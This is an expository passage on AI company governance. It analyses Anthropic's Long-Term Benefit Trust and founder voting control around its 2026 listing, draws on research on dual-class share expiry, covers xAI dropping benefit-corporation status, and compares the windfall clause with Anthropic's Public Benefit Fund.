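The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors were not always a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed six directors in early October: three elected by the Trust, one chosen by the preferred investors, and the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. The seventh seat belonged to the Trust but had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The vacancy made tied votes possible while the company was preparing its listing, and the charter then in force let the chief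 executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval, so even on a full board the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

Accounts of what the Trust can do with its seats differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Popular AI points to the prospectus, which denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be right if the Trust's power is indirect, exercised through the directors it elects. Under the September 2026 charter, the company had to tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees could then press the directors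 they had elected to block the plan, or replace those directors.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Class T has no expiry date, but shareholders always had a way to change the Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders do so without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the Trust's terms under an earlier charter took either majorities of the founders' shares, the Series A shares and the preferred stock, or 85% of the votes.

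By September 2026 the charter no longer gave shareholders a way to override the Trust. It allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. The LessWrong post inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was still secret. In October Anthropic published that agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its filing.

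Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust together but not separately, despite the founders' 50.1%. The employees take part through Class E, a stock without economic rights that Anthropic created for the listing.

The change matters most to outside investors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported an objection from Harvard Law in June, before the founders' share was public knowledge. The objection was reasonable under the older terms, since a stock market listing could have given a supermajority to funds that cared only about returns. Class F largely removes this concern, because outside shareholders cannot now assemble even a bare majority of the general vote against the founders.

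How well employees will serve as a check depends on the dispute. If the founders wanted to remove the Trust to drop safety commitments, they would have to persuade staff who may have joined because of those commitments. But if the directors appointed by the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff might well side with him, as nearly all of OpenAI's did in November 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's would have a vote unless they had left for a competitor.

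### What the listing made harder to change

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range in the previous week's prospectus. The banks exercised an option to buy another 147 million. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26 billion for Class N shares in a private sale. Both sales closed two days later, and Anthropic (2026) reported that they totalled about $119.5 billion.

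The price and valuation reported in Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, imply roughly 18 billion shares. Buyers in the public offering therefore acquired only about 6% of the company. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares, for $2 billion, so they still held most of the stock after the listing.

The company issued the Class F share immediately before the sale closed. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The existing shareholders had to approve the new charter, so this was when private investors could have insisted on a fixed expiry date or a smaller percentage.

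The preferred investors gave up other rights at about the same time. Under earlier charters, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director those investors elected. The September 2026 charter dropped this rule, and after the listing they could no longer elect their own director. In return, they could sell their shares on a public market, in a company worth about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion at its May funding round. Most investors would probably accept those terms, particularly if they didn't expect to win a fight with the founders.

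The founders and the Trust can still revise the control terms fairly easily if they act together. The Trust's directors can propose a charter amendment and the Founder LLC can pass it, unless the charter sets a higher bar or the change would harm another class of shareholders. Either side can also block an amendment, because the board must propose it and the founders must vote for it. Public shareholders, who bought their shares on these terms, can neither propose nor pass one.

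Under the economic terms, the profits belong to the holders of Class A and Class N shares, apart from whatever the company and its founders choose to give away. If a future board wanted to cap what shareholders can earn, as OpenAI once did, Class A holders would probably be entitled to a separate vote, and they would be voting to reduce the value of shares they had bought at $83 or more. The number of these holders will grow as early investors sell and as Class N shares convert to Class A on sale. This is the transitional gains trap again, but it has only begun to take effect at Anthropic because so few of the original holders have sold.

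The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. At a private company, Delaware requires plaintiffs to hold a 2% stake, and 2% of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion at May's valuation. Since November the $2 million threshold for listed companies has applied, so about 24,100 shares have been enough. A pension fund could now sue the directors for neglecting returns, or a wealthy campaigner for neglecting humanity. But the law protects informed and disinterested decisions, so the lower threshold will probably lead to more lawsuits, many of them unsuccessful.

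### Insulation and its critics

Anthropic justifies this structure by arguing that some of its decisions will have consequences far beyond the company, and that directors who answer only to shareholders would be badly placed to make them. Its prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in a Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The report also warned that Class A shareholders might have little practical influence.

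PBC status alone would not protect the company in this way, because a hostile majority of shareholders could elect a willing board and then vote to drop that status. With the Trust and Class F, a shareholder who dislikes Anthropic's spending on safety can sell their shares but cannot take control of the company. This protects the mission as long as the founders and trustees want to pursue it.

It also protects their judgement when they are wrong. Shareholders are only one source of pressure on the company, and Class F does not reduce the pressure from competitors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic refuses to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. A founder who believes that has as much reason to race as a fund manager, even with 50.1% of the votes.

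The Trust is supposed to be the check on the founders, so its independence from them matters. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January, and Anthropic (2026) said the trustees chose him in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who does the job poorly, and presumably also one who dissents.

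The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that this might preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for so much responsibility "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The most recent appointee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whom Kahn (2026) profiled in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a serious criticism, because the Trust was created on the grounds that AI companies face unusual decisions.

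For three years outsiders could judge the Trust's strength only from partial information. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for revealing that a shareholder override existed but not its terms. AI Lab Watch later obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and learned the voting thresholds, but most of its questions remained unanswered. Anthropic published the trust agreement only on 26 October 2026, about three and a half weeks before trading began. By then most of Anthropic's investors had bought their shares, and the new structure was ready to take effect.

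The last difficulty is the mission in the charter, which commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A board could cite that purpose to justify withholding a dangerous model, or to justify releasing it on the ground that a less careful rival would otherwise lead. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that such a decision must go to the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's safety committee has written authority to stop a release.

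OpenAI also made binding promises to two attorneys general, who had authority over it because its parent was a charity. Anthropic has no charitable parent. According to the lawyers' 2023 account, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The Trust is meant to benefit the public, but members of the public would have to buy shares to qualify.

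## Founder control at other listed companies, with and without an expiry date

Like many other founders, Anthropic's are keeping control while selling shares to the public. Founders commonly do this with dual-class shares, meaning two or more kinds of share with different voting power. Typically the founders hold shares with ten votes each and the public buys shares with one. Many companies with dual-class shares listed long ago, so their history shows how often the control that founders secured at listing is later revised.

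Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025. That is 41%, compared with an average of about 10% since 1980. Of the 31 technology companies that listed, 15 were dual-class. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, find about 35% for 2025 in a narrower sample, which excludes, among others, companies using a corporate form that has two share classes largely for tax reasons.

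Ritter also tracks how the shares perform over the three years after their first day of trading. The table's last column compares each company with an established one of similar size and similar price relative to book value.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
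| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Buyers of dual-class technology shares have therefore done very well on average, though a few huge successes can raise an average across 309 companies. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays in control for decades.

### Why founders hold on

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) begins with the media company Viacom, which adopted dual-class shares in 1990 under Sumner Redstone, then one of the most successful people in Hollywood. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the equity but could do nothing about it, and after his death his control was due to pass to a trust for decades. When Snap listed in 2017, its two founders were 26 and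 28 and had control for life.

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that such founders keep control even when it has become harmful, for the same reason as the controlling shareholder in Bebchuk and Roe's example, and that their incentive to do so grows as they sell shares. If a founder holds all the ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, she can keep a majority of the votes with about 9.1% of the equity. By Bebchuk and Roe's formula, she would then gain from giving up control only if doing so raised the company's value by about ten times her private benefits.

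Cases support this argument, but they don't show how common the problem is. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose an expiry clause that ends the extra votes after, say, ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them.

### Whether control gets worse with age

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested the prediction on 695 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They matched as many as they could with single-class companies of similar size, profitability and industry that had listed around the same time. They measured valuation by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

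At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies were worth 14% more on this measure. The premium lasted about six years and then became a discount. Meanwhile, the insiders' average equity stake fell from about 44% to about 34%, and the gap between their votes and their equity widened from 14.7 percentage points to 22.7 after eight years. Companies where the gap had widened lost about 0.5 of q relative to their single-class peers, while the rest lost less than half as much, and their loss was statistically insignificant. These results fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's account rather well.

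Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found a similar decline across 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. When a company announced that it would merge its share classes into one, its share price rose by 4.4% if it had been listed for twelve years or more, but did not move significantly if it had been listed for less time.

In a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, compared 157 dual-class companies that had listed over the previous fifteen years. According to the Jim Hamilton blog (2018), 71 had an expiry clause and 86 did not. The two groups' predicted valuations were comparable for the first two years, but by the seventh year they were lower for the companies without an expiry clause.

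Jackson's comparison bears most directly on expiry clauses, but it is the weakest of the three. Only companies that had listed by early 2011 could have reached their seventh year when he spoke, so the results for later years come from part of a small sample. The companies also chose their own terms, so founders who accepted an expiry clause may differ from those who refused, and that difference could explain the valuations.

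Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that they face the same difficulty. Investors may have been so keen on certain companies that the founders could get both a high price and extra votes, and that enthusiasm may later have faded. The researchers reply that this would not explain why the decline was steepest where the gap between votes and equity had grown. They also found that the early premium came mainly from companies with founders under 50 in top management, so the structure may well be worth having at first.

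Other researchers find little harm to investors. Adams and Ferreira describe work by Ronald Anderson and colleagues on large US companies from 2001 to 2017. Founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of the dual-class companies, and public shareholders in these family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than those in single-class companies without a controlling family. Anderson and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk of having a controller. In a related reply to Jackson for the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), law professor Stephen Bainbridge argued that people who buy low-vote shares know what they are getting and accept the trade-off at the price they pay.

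That is a good answer for shareholders, but a much weaker one for people who never bought a share and still have to live with the company's decisions. It also doesn't make the control any easier to revise.

Extra votes might even make control easier to transfer. Daniel Ferreira, Emanuel Ornelas and John Turner modelled an owner who knows more than any buyer about what her company is worth and uses that knowledge to hold out for a high price. If control comes with half the equity, the buyer has to purchase a lot of something he can't value, and the deal may fail. He has less to buy when control sits in a small block of shares. Some older evidence is consistent with this. Of 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998, about half had been acquired by 2004, the same rate as comparable single-class companies.

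The newer technology companies look different. Adams and Ferreira report a study by Yifat Aran, Brian Broughman and Elizabeth Pollman of 79 dual-class companies that listed with venture capital backing. Buyers acquired 16% of them, compared with 32% of similar single-class companies. Boards replaced chief executives about as often in both groups, at roughly 7% of companies a year, but a founder who gives up the chief executive's job can keep their votes.

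### Expiry by date, departure or falling stake

Kim and Michaely found that 66.2% of dual-class companies had an expiry clause, but only 6.4% had one that depended on the time since listing. Most of the other clauses took effect when insiders transferred their high-vote shares to someone else or when their combined holding fell below a threshold.

Of the triggers that can end a founder's extra votes, a date is the only one the founder cannot influence. When the review site Yelp listed in 2012, its charter set the extra votes to end after seven years. A date may also end the control of a founder who is still doing well, so Bebchuk and Kastiel would let the other shareholders extend the term.

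Clauses that end a founder's control at death or departure keep it from passing to heirs, but they don't protect against a founder who declines in office. A young founder could also keep control for a long time. Anthropic's Class F share is a variant of these clauses, since it lapses only when too few of the seven founders remain.

A falling-stake clause is aimed at founders who sell most of their shares but keep voting control. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel discuss rules that would make controllers keep a minimum share of the equity. Cremers and colleagues cite Bebchuk and Kastiel's finding that the controller owned less than 15% of the equity at about a fifth of the dual-class companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares. A threshold limits how much a founder can sell while keeping control, but she can stay in control by stopping just above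 it.

### How often founders give it up

Few companies merge their share classes unless a clause requires it. In Cremers and colleagues' sample, 124 of 695 companies, about 18%, did so within nine years of listing. The rate peaked in years four to six and then fell, so the companies that the structure had probably harmed most were not the ones abandoning it. Kim and Michaely counted 56 of 373, or 15%, though some had been listed for only about three years.

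Even these figures overstate how often founder-controlled companies move to a single share class. Adams and Ferreira cite work by Laura Field and Michelle Lowry on subsidiaries that were partly sold to the public while the corporate parent kept the high-vote shares. Of these, 30% moved to a single class within five years, against 6% of comparable companies without such a parent. Unlike most founders, a parent often plans to sell its remaining shares anyway.

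Investors tried to change the terms for new companies instead. In 2017 the index providers S&P Dow Jones and FTSE Russell decided to exclude some dual-class companies from their indices, so funds tracking those indices would not buy them. In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the two main US exchanges to require dual-class structures to expire within seven years. A *Letter to Delaware State Bar Association* (2019) sought limits in Delaware company law, and in 2021 a committee of the House of Representatives considered a bill with the same seven-year limit.

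None of this produced a general rule. The SEC's chair said in 2018 that the subject was "not on my list of near-term priorities", according to Cohen Milstein's *Placing Limits on Dual Class Stock*. S&P readmitted dual-class companies to its main US indices in 2023. The exchanges still follow a 1994 policy that lets a company list with unequal votes but bars it from reducing existing shareholders' votes afterwards, which gives founders a strong reason to secure control before they list. On Ritter's count, dual-class companies made up 20% of new listings in 2018 and 41% in 2025. These figures show little sign that the campaign deterred companies, though the share might have risen further without it.

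One likely reason is that a founder who can raise billions privately doesn't need to accept an exchange's or a pension fund's conditions. Dhruv Aggarwal and colleagues, whose work Adams and Ferreira also review, found that founder control at listing became more common when private capital was plentiful.

Legislators can end founder control that other shareholders have no power to remove. Dual-class companies accounted for half of the Belgian stock market's value in 1930, and in 1934 the Belgian parliament abolished the structure. Research on this episode found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted dual-class shares late and fell slightly at those that had started with them, though Adams and Ferreira note problems with the statistics.

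### Dropping public benefit status

Nobody owns PBC status the way a shareholder owns a ten-vote share, so nobody has to be bought out when a company drops it. In 2020, Delaware repealed its requirement for a two-thirds vote to drop the status, and an ordinary charter amendment is now normally enough.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI shows how easily a company can drop its benefit corporation status. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which The Decoder reported at the time required a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society and a published report. According to TipRanks, xAI had ended the status by 9 May 2024 and did not restore it after merging with the social network X. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission when xAI dropped the status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that the public learned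 of the change only in 2025, when CNBC found it in state records.

xAI has since become part of a company with much stronger founder control. It took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026 (Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* gives both dates). SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Musk owns about 42% of the equity and controls more than 80% of the votes, through Class B shares that carry ten votes each.

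SpaceX told investors in its registration statement that Musk will elect a majority of the board for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. He would therefore still choose most of the directors even if large new issues of Class A shares took him below half of the combined vote. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chair or director. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that officials who oversee large investment funds had objected in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he could be dismissed only if he voted against himself. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so a reform of Delaware law would not apply to it.

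Musk owns 42% of the equity, so he would gain from giving up control if doing so raised the company's value by about 1.4 times what control is worth to him personally. Most dual-class founders would need a higher multiple, but he seems to value control very highly. At Tesla, where he has no extra votes, he told investors "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders could then remove him.

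PBC status has been easier to undo than founder votes. xAI dropped it within about a year, while more than four fifths of dual-class companies still had not voluntarily merged their share classes after nine years. One case is weak evidence of how often AI companies will give up PBC status, but the rules also make it easier to end. A majority can end PBC status, whereas ending a founder's extra votes normally requires the founder's consent. So a founder with a majority of the votes can end the public purpose whenever he wants, unless someone else can block the change. The OpenAI Foundation can block it through its Class N shares, and at Anthropic the directors elected by the Trust can refuse to propose it. SpaceX is not a PBC.

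## Promises to share very large profits: the windfall clause and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

A company can promise to give away part of its future profits without changing who owns it or who votes its shares. The best-known such proposal for AI is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues set out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the University of Oxford. An AI company would sign a contract before anyone knows which company will do best, and would owe large sums only if its profits exceeded any company's to date.

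### What a company would pay

For O'Keefe and colleagues, a windfall is an annual profit of about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), instead describes a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. A percentage of GWP is much easier to check, because nobody has to agree on what counts as a breakthrough. OpenAI and Microsoft had difficulty agreeing on what counts as AGI.

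The company would pay a percentage of its profits that rises in brackets, like those of an income tax. The table applies the illustrative brackets from the 2020 report to a profit of $2 trillion in a year when gross world product (GWP) is $120 trillion.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Part of the $2 trillion in this bracket | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | nothing |
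| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $800 billion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | nothing | 50% | nothing |

The company would owe $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of its profit before tax. On a profit of $1 trillion it would owe only $8.8 billion, less than 1%, because none of that profit reaches the 20% bracket.

Few companies would owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of GWP, in the first bracket. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was in the second, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third. They included the 1% rate so that a successful company would start with small payments. Those payments would give everyone some practice and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended a binding promise.

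### Why signing early is cheap

A promise costs little if the company will probably never have to keep it, and if the payments are decades away. O’Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe about $488 billion a year. They value that promise in 2019 at $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in 2015. (They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.1 billion, which is still modest for a large technology company.)

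The cost rises steeply as a windfall gets closer. For a company with an even chance of the same profits starting in five years, the same promise would cost about $1.7 trillion. That is why O'Keefe and colleagues thought the project urgent in 2020. It is also why an AI company that signed in 2026 would probably give up far more than one that signed in 2020.

In return, the company might recruit staff more easily and face less risk of a government seizing its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, the company offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

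Directors also need a legal justification for giving away shareholders' money. Delaware companies may donate to charity, but courts expect the gift to be reasonable, and they use the limit on tax deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case on this question, the court upheld a gift to a museum without deciding whether it was 7% of the company's income or as much as 17%. With gross world product at $120 trillion, payments under the illustrative brackets would exceed 10% of profits only if profits were above about $2.3 trillion.

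For larger payments, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. A salary that large would have been absurd for the head of a small company, but the options were a reasonable award when Facebook granted them.

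This defence is weakest for the companies most likely to earn a windfall. A board that expects enormous profits within a few years can't easily claim that the promise will cost little, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing is evidence that a company doesn't expect such profits soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have a second defence because they are PBCs, whose directors don't have to show that every gift will eventually pay off for shareholders.

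### Who could enforce it

The other party to the contract would be a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could sue if the company failed to pay, but members of the public could sue only if the contract gave them that right. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting some people challenge how the distributor manages the money, but that would not help if the distributor chose not to fully enforce the contract.

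The distributor's independence also matters because two parties who agree can rewrite their contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause. If a company set up its own distributor and chose who ran it, the two could quietly reduce the payments in the year they became large. A distributor with many independent trustees, or one that answered to several governments, would be much harder to persuade, but also slower to agree to a change that everyone needed.

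The company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would stop it from shifting them to a subsidiary by counting the whole group's profits together. It also could not pay everything out as dividends first, because a company must allow for its debts before paying dividends, and a binding clause would create a debt.

A more serious possibility is that a signatory could sell its AI business to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion and two thirds of that would go to the distributor, leaving shareholders with $1 trillion. If the signatory sold the business for $2 trillion, the distributor would take two thirds of that too, leaving shareholders with only about $670 billion.

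That answer works better for a late sale than an early one. Under the illustrative brackets, a company that sold its AI business for $1 trillion before the largest profits arrived would owe less than 1% of the price. The buyer would then keep all the later profits. To prevent this, the contract would have to forbid a sale unless the buyer took over the promise.

A company can also keep its reported profit low by spending more. If it puts most of its revenue into training larger models, its market value may rise for years while it owes nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payments on market value, which managers can't hold down without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

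### Whether a court would order payment

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, considers what the distributor would receive if it won in court. Courts in England and the United States usually award damages for a broken contract. They order specific performance, which means making the party do what it promised, only when money would not be an adequate substitute. If a court valued the promise as of the day of signing, it might award something like the $1.1 billion in the earlier example, although the company had agreed to pay $488 billion a year. The company would then do better to break the contract and pay the damages.

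The objection is probably weaker once a payment is due, because the sum is then a debt and courts routinely order debtors to pay. The objection is stronger if the company breaks the contract earlier, for example by selling its AI business, because the court would have to estimate future profits.

The student suggests that the contract should name specific performance as the main remedy, and that the company should promise a unique class of shares instead of cash. A court is more likely to order a company to hand over something that the distributor could not buy elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues had already proposed a similar version, in which the company would issue shares to a nonprofit once the company's profits or market value passed a certain level. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works similarly.

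Donating shares would not solve every problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would fund rivals instead of a company that had signed the clause. They suggest the company could issue new preferred shares with a better claim on the windfall than the donated shares have. This would reassure investors, but it would also let the company weaken the public's claim each time it raised money.

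A contract also depends on courts that can enforce it. A company whose profits came to 1% of gross world product would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might defeat any lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest making it pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in court. These terms would help against a company that fought hard within the law, but would do very little if the company could safely ignore a judgment.

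No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, a project to study how the clause would work under other countries' laws, was shelved in 2023 in favor of other research. The closest precedent in the 2020 report was the profit cap at OpenAI, which had helped pay for the report's research. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, before the cap had produced anything for the public.

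A government can also tax a windfall without the company's consent, as Britain did in 1997 with its privatized utilities. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the clause to replace taxation, and tentatively suggest that a fair global tax should supersede the clause. They favour a contract partly because it could pay people in every country, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country collecting it.

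### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has promised shares instead of a percentage of profits. On 18 October 2026, a month before its stock market listing, it announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if shareholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

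Eight days later Anthropic filed its registration statement for the listing. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI and is built with Claude, quotes the terms. The company had already transferred 846,840,960 Class N shares to the Fund, equal to 5% of its shares as of 30 June, including those it might have to issue under options and similar rights. Token Runner found no mention of a shareholder vote in the filing. At the listing price of $83, the Fund's shares were worth about $70 billion.

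The announcement left the size of the later additions unclear. Suppose Anthropic's value rises tenfold. If each step is 50% above the one before, the fifth comes at about 7.6 times the starting value and the sixth at 11.4 times, so the company would pass five steps. The board could then add 10%, for a total of 15%. If each step is instead half of the starting value, the company would pass 18 steps, and the board could add 36%, for a total of 41%.

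The registration statement supports the first reading. It allows an addition each time the share price rises "50% above the prior share price milestone", beginning with the listing price. The first milestone is therefore $124.50 and the second $186.75. The price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. Growth in the company's total value from selling new shares doesn't count toward a milestone.

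Even 15% is slightly too high, because each addition increases the total number of shares. If the board issued new shares equal to 2% of the existing ones at each of the five steps, the Fund would end up with about 14%. The about 1.1 billion new shares that Anthropic sold in the public offering also diluted the Fund's original stake, from 5% of the June total to about 4.7%, before counting the private sale to technology companies.

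The Fund could still be more generous than a windfall clause over a wide range of outcomes. The next table compares the payment under the clause, assuming a GWP of $120 trillion, with a 5% or 15% stake's share of the same profit.

| Annual profit | Windfall clause | 5% stake | 15% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion |
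| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| $5 trillion | $770.8 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |

The clause would yield more than a 5% stake at profits above about $1.5 trillion, and more than a 15% stake above about $4.6 trillion. This comparison ignores tax and slightly overstates the stake's yield, because a shareholder receives cash only when the company pays a dividend or someone buys the shares. But a stake has value from the start, so the Fund could sell shares and give money away next year, whereas a windfall clause might never pay anything.

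### What the board can still change

The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so until it gives something away, the Anthropic shares it holds still belong indirectly to Anthropic's shareholders. If Anthropic paid a dividend, the Fund's part would go to Anthropic's own subsidiary. The company's accountants don't treat the shares as outstanding while the Fund holds them. The October transfer therefore cost the other shareholders nothing, and it has not yet given any member of the public a claim on the company.

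Anthropic's board decides where the Fund's money goes until the board approves a separate governance structure, which the company has promised to describe in the coming months. According to Token Runner, the Fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. The board also controls later additions to the Fund and may issue less than 2%, or nothing, at any step.

Anthropic considered setting up the Fund as a tax-exempt charity, but chose a company so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. This is a good reason, because nobody yet knows who will need the money most, and a charity with a narrow purpose might be unable to help them. Anthropic has already ruled out spending the Fund's shares on lobbying or political giving.

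But the same people who made the promise can weaken it. A board that needed cash could leave the shares where they are for twenty years or skip every addition. Nobody outside the company appears to have a contract that would let them object. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position because it is a separate charity that owns its stake, and two attorneys general can take its directors to court. Anthropic's shareholders could sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, but most of them would gain if the Fund gave away less.

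The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some protection, because a board elected mostly by disinterested trustees is more likely than most to use its discretion generously. The board could also limit that discretion by giving an independent body the Fund's shares and a warrant for the later additions. A future board would then need that body's consent to cancel them.

Announcing the Fund before the listing had an unusual advantage. People who bought shares in November could read that the board might issue up to another 2% at each milestone and could adjust what they paid, so they would have little reason to complain if the board later did so. If the board tried to give away much more than the published terms allow, the buyers could fairly object that the price they paid did not account for it.

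### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away most of their wealth. Fortune (2026) described the pledge in June, four months before the Fund, as 80% of their wealth, while Anthropic's announcement refers to 80% of their shares. Employees can also pledge shares, which the company matches. About half of employees take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Matching cost the company $541 million in 2025.

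Anthropic estimates that these commitments total roughly 20% of its shares. The Fund accounts for 5%, so the pledges and the matching make up about 15%, worth more than $200 billion at the listing price. The company has not published how much of this comes from the founders.

The legal form of a personal pledge affects how firm it is. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their wealth but cannot be forced to, with the Founders Pledge, which legally commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn when they sell their shares. Public descriptions of the Anthropic founders' pledge mention no contract that a charity could enforce. If it is only a statement of intent, each founder can change their mind without asking the board, the Trust or the other founders.

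A completed gift is much harder to undo. Once a founder has given shares to an independent charity, the charity owns them and can spend the proceeds as its own rules allow. But the charity doesn't necessarily control the votes. Dario Amodei already votes the stock of two charities, and the founders would keep their Class F share no matter how much they gave away.

The pledge could therefore make the founders' control harder to reverse. If they own 10% of the company, giving away 80% of their shares would leave them with 2%. By Bebchuk and Roe's formula, the company's value would then have to rise by 49 times the private value of control, rather than nine times, before the founders gained by giving it up. They may care about the charities' gains as much as their own, in which case the formula overstates their reluctance. But the charities could not make them give up control.

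## Government shareholdings by agreement: Intel, the 2008 bailouts and OpenAI's offer

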